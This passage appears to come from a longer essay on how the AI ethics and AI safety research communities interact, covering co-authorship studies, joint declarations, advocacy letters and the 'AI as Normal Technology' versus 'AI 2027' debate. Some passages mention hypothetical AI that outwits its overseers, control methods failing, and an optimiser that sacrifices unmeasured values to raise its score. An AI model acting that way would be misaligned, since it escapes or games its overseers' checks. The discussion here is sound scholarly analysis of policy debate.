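Roytburg and Miller looked at who wrote papers instead of interpreting what the papers say. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that were not about either field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

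Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to classify authors. They labeled authors "safety" if their papers matched only safety terms, "ethics" if their papers matched only ethics terms, and "mixed" otherwise. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection, linking any two who had written together.

The 83.1 per cent of links that stay within one camp is well above what chance would produce. The network has 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors, so if they had picked partners at random from the two camps, about half of the links would have stayed inside one. Safety authors are slightly more insular, with 73.5 per cent of their links going to other safety authors, compared with 68.2 per cent for ethics authors. (The overall figure can be higher than both because a link between the camps counts once overall, but once against each camp.)

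However, these three percentages fit together exactly if every link has a safety author or an ethics author at each end. That leaves no category for the 2,328 mixed authors, about half of the network. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left out the mixed authors' links or assigned each mixed author to a side. If they left the links out, the 83.1 per cent describes only how specialists choose their collaborators and excludes the people most likely to work with both camps.

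The keywords define each camp only roughly. "Explainability" is on the safety list, but ethics researchers have long studied how to explain an automated decision to the person it affects, so one who used the word could count as a mixed author without speaking to anyone in AI safety. "AI governance" is on the ethics list, although it is also a large part of safety work. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that drawing the line between the camps differently would give different numbers.

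Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the bridging connections between the two fields, but their detailed results are about authors. They find that 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers run through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. They conclude that exchange between the fields is fragile and depends on a handful of brokers.

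I don't think the comparison they made supports this very well.

When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random across the same network, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Most co-authorship networks depend on prolific authors to connect them, and the divide between ethics and safety adds very little to that dependence.

Chains of co-authorship are better evidence of separation. A chain of five links or fewer connects 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are assigned at random. But such chains connect only 15 per cent of pairs of ethics authors, against 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety authors. By this measure, ethics authors are slightly further from one another than from safety authors. Safety advocates who address an offer to "AI ethics" are writing to a loose collection of groups, and nobody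 can accept or refuse for all of them.

### Outside the conferences

Both counts leave out most of the places where the two communities argue. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists social media, preprints, the press and public wagers between researchers among them. Roytburg and Miller used only conference proceedings. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included some preprints on the safety side but no blog posts, and they acknowledge that their data may not reflect debates on social media or on forums such as LessWrong.

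The two collections of conference papers leave out important parts of this exchange. The pause letter, the reply to it, and the offers from Dan Hendrycks and Gideon Futerman all appeared outside the conferences. The reply is one of the clearest refusals from the ethics side. A scholar could have argued about AI safety online every week since 2023 and still seem, in these collections, not to have engaged with it if her conference papers were all about hiring software.

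The two counts also cannot show why people write what they do. Two researchers may never write together because they disagree deeply or because they have never met. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out funding, lobbying and the social differences between the communities, which they say may be the main drivers of confrontation.

### What researchers told interviewers

Bo and colleagues came closer to people's reasons by surveying 93 researchers and interviewing 17 for a paper from August 2026. They mainly wanted to know why so little work on AI safety and ethics involves human participants, but they also asked about collaboration. They grouped the survey respondents by type of work instead of by camp. The 32 technical researchers included people working on alignment, and the 26 sociotechnical ones included people working on fairness. Another 25 worked on governance and 10 on philosophy or ethical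 theory.

The technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than the sociotechnical and governance groups did. Even so, 77 of the 93 people said they worked in more than one area.

The survey also included a small test of whether the groups see the dangers differently. Participants rated four scenarios: biased AI decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring; human extinction caused by AI with the wrong goals; programmers losing their skills; and the decline of smaller languages. On average, they considered the first two riskier than the others, and they thought biased decisions were much more likely to be happening already. The groups' overall risk ratings did not differ significantly, but the survey had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate difference.

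The survey is weak evidence against the idea that the fields stay apart because they disagree about how serious the risks are. Most participants came through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings the two communities together. People who think that talk of extinction is a dangerous distraction have less reason to attend, so the survey probably under-represents the scholars most likely to refuse an offer of common cause.

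Some of the interviewees thought that the two communities wanted the same things and differed mainly in their methods. "The methods are different, but the mental structure is the same," said one, who worked on the philosophical side. This interviewee had found it hard to connect experts on the human side of AI with people who wanted to learn from them. Bo and colleagues conclude that the barrier is access to people and knowledge rather than disagreement about what matters. They base this mostly on two interviews, too few to explain a divide between thousands of researchers, but it could plausibly explain why someone with no objection to AI safety might never write about it.

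Career pressure is another possible reason. One doctoral student, whose supervisor cared mainly about improving benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. The student meant work on the social side of AI, not the dispute between ethics and safety, but the same pressure could keep researchers from publishing their views on either field.

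Contact was difficult even at a conference designed for both communities. A governance researcher said that "the safety groups have money and presence" there. A sociotechnical researcher felt that attempts to bridge the fields had been superficial and "didn't quite work this year", but still wanted the two sides to keep talking, as long as nobody expected them to eliminate their differences completely.

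## Scholars who accepted, and on what conditions

Few ethics papers try to bridge the two fields. The clearest acceptances appeared instead in public remarks, an article in *Science*, a declaration at the United Nations and the committees of a new association. These scholars rarely signed what safety advocates had drafted, and more often helped to write their own terms. Their most common condition was that more people should have a say in what counts as safe.

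### Nelson's remark of June 2023

Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had left the White House that February after leading the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on matters such as algorithmic discrimination and data privacy. A few weeks after the extinction statement, she signed a statement from the FAccT conference calling for policy based on existing research into AI's harms. VentureBeat reported that she also passed on the view of the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, a group at her institute with members from different sectors and disciplines. Its members agreed that both present harms, which they thought had been "unattended to", and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" deserve urgent attention.

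Nelson conceded about as much as Dan Hendrycks had asked of critics in May, when he wanted them to stop treating the two problems as alternatives. She attached no conditions and did not say how to divide money or staff between them if both are urgent. She granted the safety side its main point, but she had signed the same conference statement as Timnit Gebru, one of that side's harshest critics.

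### The *Science* article

Nelson and Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, set out the conditions in July in *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). They objected that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harm from current systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and was planning a summit on AI safety. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda then guiding research priorities was inadequate, and that only a sociotechnical approach could "truly limit current and potential dangers".

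Lazar and Alondra Nelson accepted that governments' AI safety work should cover both present and future dangers, but objected to a purely technical approach. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes the aim as placing the risks of a technical system within the larger social systems it belongs to. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, for example, a purely technical project might train it to refuse such requests. A sociotechnical project would also examine why the company released the model so early, who could have stopped the release, and whether firms that sell synthetic DNA check their customers.

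The argument works well for dangers like this one, because so much depends on what people decide. It is harder to apply to the case that worries safety researchers most, a system that can outwit whoever supervises it. Good institutions might prevent or delay the building of such a system, but anyone who did build one would still need a technical means of controlling it. Lazar seems to accept this. Opening a workshop that November, he said the best hope was to integrate deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power. If "sociotechnical" includes the technical work, a safety researcher can accept the condition without giving up much.

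Some people outside both communities dislike the idea of a broader AI safety. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who found it absurd to confuse threats to civilisation with the question of who appears in AI-generated pictures. But he chose an easy example to ridicule, and a wrongful arrest would have been harder to dismiss.

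### Putting the condition into practice

Lazar helped organise the workshop, held at Stanford University on 16 and 17 November 2023. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* that it brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability.

Several speakers criticised AI safety as it stood. Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA described a close-knit community with close ties to effective altruism and its own vocabulary, founding texts and online forums. She also thought ethics researchers could learn from how well it organises itself. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had criticised the pause letter for a different reason, said that alignment research wrongly assumes there is a single set of human wishes for AI to match. Marie-Therese Png of Oxford wanted people in the Global South, whose cheap labour AI developers rely on, to share in decisions about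 AI, including what counts as a risk.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, supported the demand for wider participation with a theorem from AI safety that he had proved with Simon Zhuang. It concerns someone who cares about several independent things but can measure only some of them. She scores an optimiser, such as an AI system in training, on the things she can measure. The optimiser sacrifices unmeasured things whenever doing so raises its score, because losing them doesn't lower the score. Under fairly mild assumptions, the result eventually becomes arbitrarily bad by her own standards.

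Hadfield-Menell then interpreted the same mathematics in a second way, with different people caring about different things. If the score leaves out something one person cares about, that person ends up worse off rather than just missing the benefits. For example, if a video site's software maximises viewing time and abusive videos about a small minority keep everyone else watching, the software will recommend more and more of them, because the minority's distress is not part of the score.

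Some in the audience wondered how well this applies to real systems, where the things people care about are often connected. If the abuse also drove most viewers away, for example, limiting it would serve the software's objective. The theorem is also limited as an argument for participation, because it shows only why a designer should count everybody's interests, which a well-informed designer could in principle do without consulting anybody. Png wanted the people affected to take part in the decisions, and that needs a separate argument about power or legitimacy.

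Two AI companies had already consulted the public on how their models should behave. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind presented a study in which focus groups drawn from four marginalised groups in the United States, including women and African Americans, discussed a language model's answers. Researchers distilled the discussions into rules for the model. These rules differed in important ways from ones that developers had written, and participants said the process made them feel empowered. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described a project in which a representative sample of 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a model and voted on them. The team trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own. The two models performed equally well, and the one trained on the public's principles showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

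Arguably, neither project met Lazar and Nelson's condition, because the companies still set most of the terms. In the DeepMind study, researchers wrote the rules, and the audience questioned whether a leading AI developer gave the process any democratic legitimacy. The Anthropic project kept a principle only if enough people agreed on it, which may favour majority views. Participants said that community advocacy groups, who may know a lot about the harm, are largely missing from AI safety work. Both projects came so soon after the *Science* article that they can hardly be a response to it. They are stronger evidence that companies can consult the public than that ethics scholars persuaded them to do so.

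The later *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* draws on Lazar and Nelson. It reports significant overlap in what people on different sides want from AI, despite past conflict over priorities, and proposes extending safety work to cover the interactions between AI and the people around it.

### A joint declaration

In September 2024, Nelson agreed terms with Yoshua Bengio, a leading safety advocate, and the two sponsored *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Twenty-one researchers and policy specialists signed it in connection with a high-level meeting at the United Nations in New York.

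The signatories committed to ten points. They would prioritise research on alignment and robustness, along with "the mitigation of both ongoing harms and anticipated risks". They would consider effects on future generations, including possible "major global risks", without discounting present harm. They also promised to practise open science and to work across disciplines, from hardware security to cultural studies. They wrote that researchers from every part of the world should take part, and that everyone who designs or deploys AI should safeguard human rights, privacy and fairness.

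The text clearly reflects both Lazar and Nelson's demand for a broader study of safety and Bengio's worries about more powerful systems, though it slightly favours Bengio's concerns. The signatories named alignment as a research priority but mentioned fairness only as a principle for developers to respect, and they never mentioned discrimination.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI-testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, and Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, signed the ten points alongside Hendrycks and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. This is the clearest case of established people from both communities signing the same commitments. But none of them had to give up much, because the ten points would not stop any company from building anything. That may be why a senior vice president of Google's parent company and the founder of Alibaba Cloud could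 sign too.

It is unclear what came of the declaration. The UN later set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members have backgrounds ranging from technical AI and safety to policy and ethics, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. However, GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"* reports that a UN advisory body that included Nelson had published its own recommendations on AI a week before the declaration. The panel might well have been set up without the declaration.

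### A shared association

The name of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI expresses the offer to pursue both safety and ethics. CDAC Network, an affiliated humanitarian organisation, traces the association to the government summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. After momentum towards international cooperation stalled, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and prominent safety advocate, chaired a steering committee from May 2024. The association became a nonprofit that November and held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. It now has more than 2,000 members. Its leaders want to develop AI that is provably safe and ethical, and are pressing for enforceable rules that go beyond industry self-regulation.

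The most surprising member of its first council is Margaret Mitchell, one of the "Stochastic Parrots" authors who had replied sharply to the pause letter. She serves on the council's community committee with Sasha Luccioni, her colleague at the AI company Hugging Face; Rossi of IBM; and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the social effects of data and AI. Another member, CDAC's director Helen McElhinney, will chair a working group on people's right to know when AI is shaping decisions about them, a classic demand of AI ethics. The University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has also become an affiliate.

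Mitchell may have joined to keep present harms on the agenda, and her seat does not show that she has changed her mind about longtermism or the pause letter. Even so, working inside a body that safety advocates helped to found goes well beyond agreeing with them on paper. It is less clear how much influence the ethics members have. The council also deals with research, policy and education, and ethics scholars would gain more by shaping the association's research and policy than by helping with its community work.

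### Who signed the public statements

Three petitions organised by safety groups may also show which scholars accepted: the 2023 extinction statement, a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and the 2026 Pro-Human declaration.

The first 50 names on the Center for AI Safety's list for the extinction statement include 12 people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Only two of the 50 are clearly from the ethics side. They are Atoosa Kasirzadeh, then at the University of Edinburgh, who later co-wrote the study of how each field's papers treat the other, and Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI. Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI governance at the University of Toronto, is harder to place. The list doesn't include signers' reasons. Croak's signature is probably weaker evidence of common cause than Kasirzadeh's, because Croak was a vice president at Google and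 took little professional risk by joining Google DeepMind's chief executive in signing.

The Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, and it has attracted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) and the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* together name about 30 signatories, none of them best known for research on fairness or accountability. The closest are Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. Robinson gave a reason that many ethics scholars could share. She said AI could advance human rights and help tackle inequality, but that the pursuit of superintelligence threatens "the very foundations of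 our common humanity".

An institute that wants newspapers to cover its petition will name Prince Harry before someone who audits hiring software, so the choice of names is weak evidence of whether ethics scholars signed. Many fairness researchers could be among the other 71,000 signatories.

The Future of Life Institute's list of endorsers for the Pro-Human declaration includes Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute before she moved to Signal, and Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor at the Sorbonne who has worked on the ethics of robots and AI. Marc Rotenberg and his Center for AI and Digital Policy also endorsed the declaration, as did Darío Maestro, the legal director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project.

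Many of the best-known people in AI ethics are not on the list, including Gebru, Emily Bender, Mitchell and Kate Crawford, as well as Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, whose audits exposed bias in commercial face analysis. More than 200 organisations endorsed the declaration, but DAIR, AI Now, Data & Society and Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League did not.

Some of these absences may not be refusals. Nelson and Lazar are missing, though they had publicly accepted that AI safety should deal with both present and future dangers. Mitchell is missing too, though she sits on the council of a joint association. A scholar might not have heard of the declaration, or might have an employer who discourages political endorsements. She might want the rules on liability but not the ban on superintelligence, or might not want to appear on a list with Steve Bannon.

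Signatures are only a little easier to interpret. Whittaker's does not show that she has stopped thinking of existential risk as a "ghost story", since the declaration also opposes AI monopolies and the misuse of personal data, which she has criticised for years. The Project Liberty Institute, which promotes people's control over their data, is the only endorser on the list that explains its decision. It strongly supported AI that empowers people instead of replacing them, and added that some of the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". Anyone can endorse the declaration, and one endorser is a seventh-grader, so the number of names means little. An endorsement from an organisation with a reputation to protect is better evidence, but mainly that it is willing to campaign beside safety groups, and much less that it agrees with them about extinction.

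### Already between the camps

Some of the scholars who accepted were plausibly never really on the ethics side, so the offers may not have persuaded them. Kasirzadeh signed the extinction statement and the FAccT statement within weeks of each other in 2023. Dori-Hacohen had written about AI and existential risk before the quarrel began, and Rotenberg signed the pause letter. Lazar objected to how people studied AI safety but never to the subject.

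The objection that those who accepted already stood between the camps fits Nelson less well. Her best-known work on AI was about civil rights, and she was among the most prominent supporters to sign the FAccT statement. The objection does not fit Mitchell at all, because she was among the clearest opponents of the pause letter in March 2023. If joining an association with Russell were enough to put her between the camps, no acceptance from the ethics side could count as evidence.

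Some people in AI safety also signed a statement from the ethics community, issued by ACM FAccT. The signatories include the safety researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Alan Chan, who had helped collect signatures for the extinction statement. By the summer of 2023 there was already a middle group with members from both communities.

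A weaker version of the objection, that the offers persuaded few fairness researchers, is harder to answer. The people who signed both the 2023 FAccT statement and the 2026 Pro-Human declaration seem to come mostly from the safety side, among them Krueger, Hadfield-Menell and David Manheim. If three years of offers had persuaded many fairness researchers, more of them should probably appear on both lists, even though some sympathetic scholars may have had reasons not to sign.

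The ethics scholars who accepted may also have had policy work in common. Nelson had worked in the White House and advised the UN, Rossi co-chairs an OECD expert group on the future of AI, and Rotenberg runs a policy organisation. People who advise governments have to deal with whatever worries ministers and voters, and in 2023 that increasingly included extinction. A researcher who studies bias in medical software has no such reason to take a position on extinction. With so few cases this is partly guesswork, but it would explain why acceptance appeared much more readily in declarations and committees than in research papers.

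## Cooperation at a distance

Other ethics scholars wanted some of the same policies as safety advocates but did not want to join their cause. Seth Lazar took this position with the AI developer Jeremy Howard and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan on 30 May 2023, the day the extinction statement came out. They replied that extreme risks from future AI "should be part of that conversation, but they should not dominate it" (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan 2023). That July, Lazar and Alondra Nelson set out their conditions for AI safety.

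They argued that people misusing AI could do the same damage as a rogue system, and much sooner. They also saw no reason to trust society with future dangers if it would not deal with present ones. They wanted institutions that would reduce existing risks and be ready for new ones. Many organisations that later cooperated with safety advocates on particular policies used some version of this last argument, that work on present harms lays the groundwork for everything else.

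### The FAccT statement

In June, members of the FAccT community published a five-sentence statement welcoming the "growing calls" to develop AI in a way that protects the public interest and fundamental rights. They did not mention extinction or a pause. They wrote that in their research they had long anticipated harm from AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability" and had shown how to design, audit or resist such systems. "We already have tools to help build a safer technological future," they wrote, and they called on policymakers to use them.

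VentureBeat counted more than 150 signatories during the conference, and FAccT now lists more than 250. They include Timnit Gebru, Alondra Nelson and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for arguing that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence. They could sign the same text because signing it did not commit them to a view on how likely a catastrophe is.

The statement let ethics researchers respond to the extinction headlines without arguing about extinction, and remind governments that they already had experts to consult. But the signatories named no law, agency or tool, so a minister could agree with all of it without acting. The claim about tools is also much truer of biased hiring software than of a system that can outwit its overseers.

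Advocacy organisations made more specific proposals. According to FAccT's programme, staff from the Center for Democracy & Technology, Data & Society and the AI Now Institute helped run a session at the same conference on how researchers could engage in current policy debates. Within a year, all three were lobbying the new government AI safety institutes.

### Bletchley and the American institute

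Twelve of the organisations and individuals at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 issued a joint statement, which the AI Now Institute published. Most were from the ethics side, including Nelson, Deborah Raji and the Algorithmic Justice League, but the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, also signed. The signatories acknowledged that fears about the most advanced models may have motivated the summit, but they wanted governments to regulate the full range of risks and to start by enforcing existing laws.

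The twelve also wanted independent testing at every stage of an AI system's development and use, legal liability when things go wrong, and new powers for regulators to punish companies. They wanted any research institutes that came out of the summit to be independent of industry and to study AI in the places where people use it. They said governments should require transparency and testing without waiting for more research, and called action on present harms "critical groundwork" for dealing with whatever came later.

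By attending, they could press these demands just as governments were planning the institutes. They also won the support of an organisation concerned with extreme risks. But their attendance lent some credibility to a summit whose guest list they thought unfair. Governments had invited only a small part of civil society, and the twelve said they could not speak for the rest.

The United States put its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement standards. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Society Letter to Secretary Raimondo* (2024), 21 organisations told the commerce secretary, who oversaw NIST, what they expected of the institute. The signatories included trade unions and civil rights groups, and some belonged to the institute's consortium. They accepted that new risks deserve "some attention",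 but not at the expense of work on existing harms such as racial bias in medicine and arbitrary decisions about welfare benefits.

They argued that this order would serve both purposes, because methods for finding and fixing today's harms are "evergreen". For example, testing a system before release and measuring its effects afterwards could expose discrimination and also help protect against AI hijacking critical infrastructure.

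The letter was polite, but a footnote quoted a congressional committee's complaint that research on AI ending the world is "often self-referential". Data & Society, which had helped coordinate the letter, described it publicly as a response to the focus on "speculative" existential risks.

The groundwork argument is stronger for laws than for technical methods. To check hiring software for discrimination, an auditor might compare how it treats similar applicants of different races. To find out whether a model could attack a power grid, testers need expert hackers and a simulated network. The skills barely overlap, but both kinds of tester need a legal right to inspect the system and a regulator who can act on what they find. But regulators tend to improve by learning from past accidents, which works for harms that happen thousands of times but not for a catastrophe that nobody survives.

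The argument is therefore a good reason to start with present harms when writing laws, but a weaker one when deciding whom to hire. NIST was hiring many people, and the 21 organisations appreciated that it had quickly brought in experts on novel risks, but asked it to find staff for its other work too.

### Asking for the same money

NIST's budget had just been cut, and the 21 organisations recognised that it might have to make "hard choices". With a fixed budget, more work on algorithmic harms would mean less work on something else. Five weeks later, some of the organisations tried to get NIST's budget increased.

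On 23 April, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and four partners, including the Center for AI Safety, published a letter asking Congress to meet NIST's $48 million request for the account that funds such research. More than 80 organisations signed, including the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Seven of the 21 organisations behind the March letter also signed, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Public Citizen. This is probably the clearest case of cooperation at a distance. The seven had already said publicly what they wanted the institute to do, and could now support its funding without agreeing with the safety groups about its priorities.

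Those who signed had to accept an awkward association with OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir, which also signed. AI Now and Data & Society did not sign. At Bletchley, AI Now had called for research independent of industry, so the companies' involvement may have put it off, though it may also have had an ordinary reason for not signing.

New America's Open Technology Institute signed both letters about NIST. Between the two, it joined a letter urging the commerce secretary to protect openness in AI (Open Technology Institute, *OTI Joins Civil Society Organizations and Academics*, 2024). Many safety advocates want to restrict the most powerful open models, because developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The institute could oppose them on this and, a month later, still ask for the same funding as they did. Belonging to a formal alliance might have made that harder.

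The results were modest. In 2025 the US government renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In March 2026, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and 17 other organisations praised NIST's work on consistent standards, but were still asking it to include civil rights principles in its guidance on testing language models and to encourage specific tests for areas such as housing and lending. The 21 organisations had wanted much the same two years earlier. The change of administration in 2025 probably affected the results more than anyone's choice of allies did.

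### AlgorithmWatch

The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch kept a greater distance. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously and is open to borrowing forecasting and other quantitative methods if they serve justice and autonomy. They accepted that future people matter and thought work on accountability and long-term safety could in theory inform each other. But they said that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while longtermist calculations dominate.

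Loi and his co-authors object that longtermist arithmetic lets even a 1 per cent chance of extinction outweigh any present harm. A right not to suffer discrimination is hard to include in such a calculation, so it tends to be left out. They also point out that the 1 per cent would be an opinion, because nobody can observe how often superintelligence destroys civilisations in the way an insurer can observe car accidents.

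The second objection is stronger than the first. A 1 per cent chance of killing the eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so someone who believed the 1 per cent estimate could put extinction first without being a longtermist. Whether anyone has good grounds for that estimate matters much more.

Loi and colleagues also suggest a different path to catastrophe, in which human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone's existence. They think longtermists give this path too little attention because it is hard to model. But some safety advocates have made similar arguments. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, for example, warned that mass surveillance could help make a dictatorship permanent. On this point, at least, the two sides seem to have enough common ground for a conversation.

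AlgorithmWatch's approach protects its own priorities well. The organisation can keep assessing how AI affects fundamental rights, or testing whether chatbots' election safeguards recognise regional candidates, without having to justify this work by its effect on extinction risk. But it asks longtermists to give up their method of weighing risks before a real dialogue can begin, a condition few people would accept. The approach also offers little to safety advocates who were never longtermists. AlgorithmWatch is therefore a borderline case, close to refusal.

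### From the pause letter to the missing quadrant

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor changed their relationship with AI safety more than anyone else in this group. They had studied how organisations make decisions about people using software that predicts, for example, crime or child abuse, and both had signed the FAccT statement. In March 2023 they had criticised the pause letter in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, for replacing three real problems with speculative versions.

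The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter warned of machine-made propaganda, asked whether machines should take every job, and raised the prospect of runaway superintelligence. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan were more worried about people trusting careless uses of AI, companies using artists' work without payment, and hackers taking over AI assistants with access to personal data. As an example of careless use, they cited the news site CNET, which had found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles drafted with an automated tool.

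They accepted that people should think about AI's long-term impact, but wrote that "sci-fi worries" had drawn resources away from more pressing risks. They also thought containment was impractical, because the knowledge needed to build language models was already widespread and one model roughly as capable as GPT-3 could run on a 2020 laptop. They preferred that governments regulate AI products like other consumer goods.

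#### Policies that need no compromise

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt slowly even when the technology improves fast. It treats the risk of an uncontrollable AI as speculative, and argues that discrimination, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more if AI is a normal technology.

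They did not expect evidence to settle their disagreement with people who fear superintelligence, and they did not think governments could simply compromise. Letting only a few licensed companies build powerful models would make it easier to watch for a dangerous superintelligence, but it would also give those companies more power, and a flaw in one model could affect every hospital and bank that relies on it. Releasing powerful models openly would have the opposite effects. A government that did a little of each might get some of both dangers.

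Narayanan and Kapoor therefore looked for policies that would help no matter who was right. These included transparency rules, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reports of serious incidents, early warning systems and more research on risks. They hoped that people with very different beliefs could support them all. They opposed most nonproliferation policies, their term for limits on who can have powerful AI, including licences for building it. Their position rules out the main proposal that the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice made to Congress.

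Their argument was partly about democracy. They wrote that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Safety advocates could reply that, if they are right about superintelligence, waiting for agreement before acting also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

#### Common ground with *AI 2027*

The best-known opposing view, *AI 2027*, came out in the same month. It is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. One of its authors was Scott Alexander, the blogger who in 2022 had wanted people worried about racist AI to join those worried about "murderbots". In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that people can control AI without first getting it to share their aims.

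Narayanan and Kapoor thought this reply mostly failed to address their argument. In September 2025, they warned in their newsletter, by then renamed AI as Normal Technology, that mixing the two worldviews could produce an inconsistent "hodgepodge". But they thought agreement on policy mattered more than agreement on beliefs. They argued that if the two sides could not pass even the easy measures together, there was little hope for the radical ones favoured by people worried about superintelligence.

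By then they were working on a joint text. At a workshop in July, Kapoor and an *AI 2027* author had joined others in looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and the group was surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, wrote a first draft, and the two sides rewrote it until everyone could accept it. Asterisk published the result in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with eleven points of agreement.

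Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that a secret burst of AI progress would be dangerous. The *AI 2027* team conceded that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and that AI will remain a normal technology until it can do virtually everything people can. Both sides called for independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems.

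These commitments are more substantial than those in the FAccT statement or the Manhattan Declaration. But none of the eleven points concerns discrimination, surveillance or working conditions, although Narayanan and Kapoor had said that, if their own view was right, such problems were more important than catastrophe. The authors were mainly comparing forecasts of AI progress, which partly explains the omission. Still, an ethics scholar could fairly say that the two sides had agreed mostly on the safety side's concerns.

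The agreement might also be short-lived. In November 2025, the three *AI 2027* authors who worked on the text gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for AI that matches top human experts at nearly everything. They expect most ways of controlling AI to fail once such systems exist, unless someone has solved alignment.

#### A position between the camps

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a nonprofit research lab called STABL. They chart views about AI on two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation and the habits of organisations.

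Kapoor and his co-authors put people who think superintelligence will overcome all obstacles in one corner. This group includes many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who want to keep people safe mainly by slowing AI's progress. In the opposite corner, Kapoor and his co-authors put people who understand the obstacles well but treat existing institutions as fixed and try to protect them from change. They want more work in a third corner, where people take both AI's power and the obstacles seriously.

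Kapoor and his co-authors give the example of medicine, where some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly and others answer that clinical trials will still take years. They accept the second point but also want to ask whether drug testing could become faster without becoming less safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor's research priorities have moved towards questions that safety researchers care about. In September 2025, they explained that they rarely discussed AI improving itself because they did not think it would lead to superintelligence. The first item on the research agenda in the 2026 essay is how to measure progress towards self-improving AI. Their view of containment has changed much less. They still expect highly capable models to be widely available, and they want governments to focus on making society resilient, with alignment as only one of several defences.

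They have also moved away from parts of AI ethics. When they renamed their newsletter, they said they were shifting focus from AI's present and near-term effects to its medium-term future. Their criticism of people who work on limiting the use of AI could also apply to many ethics campaigners. The criticism is fair to people who oppose self-driving cars merely because the technology is new, if the cars are safer than human drivers. It would be much less fair to a campaigner who wants to stop the police using biased face-matching software, because she may be asking for a change in how the police work.

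This position may give the new lab influence. According to Bommasani's website, he was the lead author of a California report that led to the first American laws on frontier AI. He also chaired work on the European Union's code of practice for AI and contributed to the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. In all of these projects, people from both communities can work on rules without first agreeing about extinction.

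### Separate agendas

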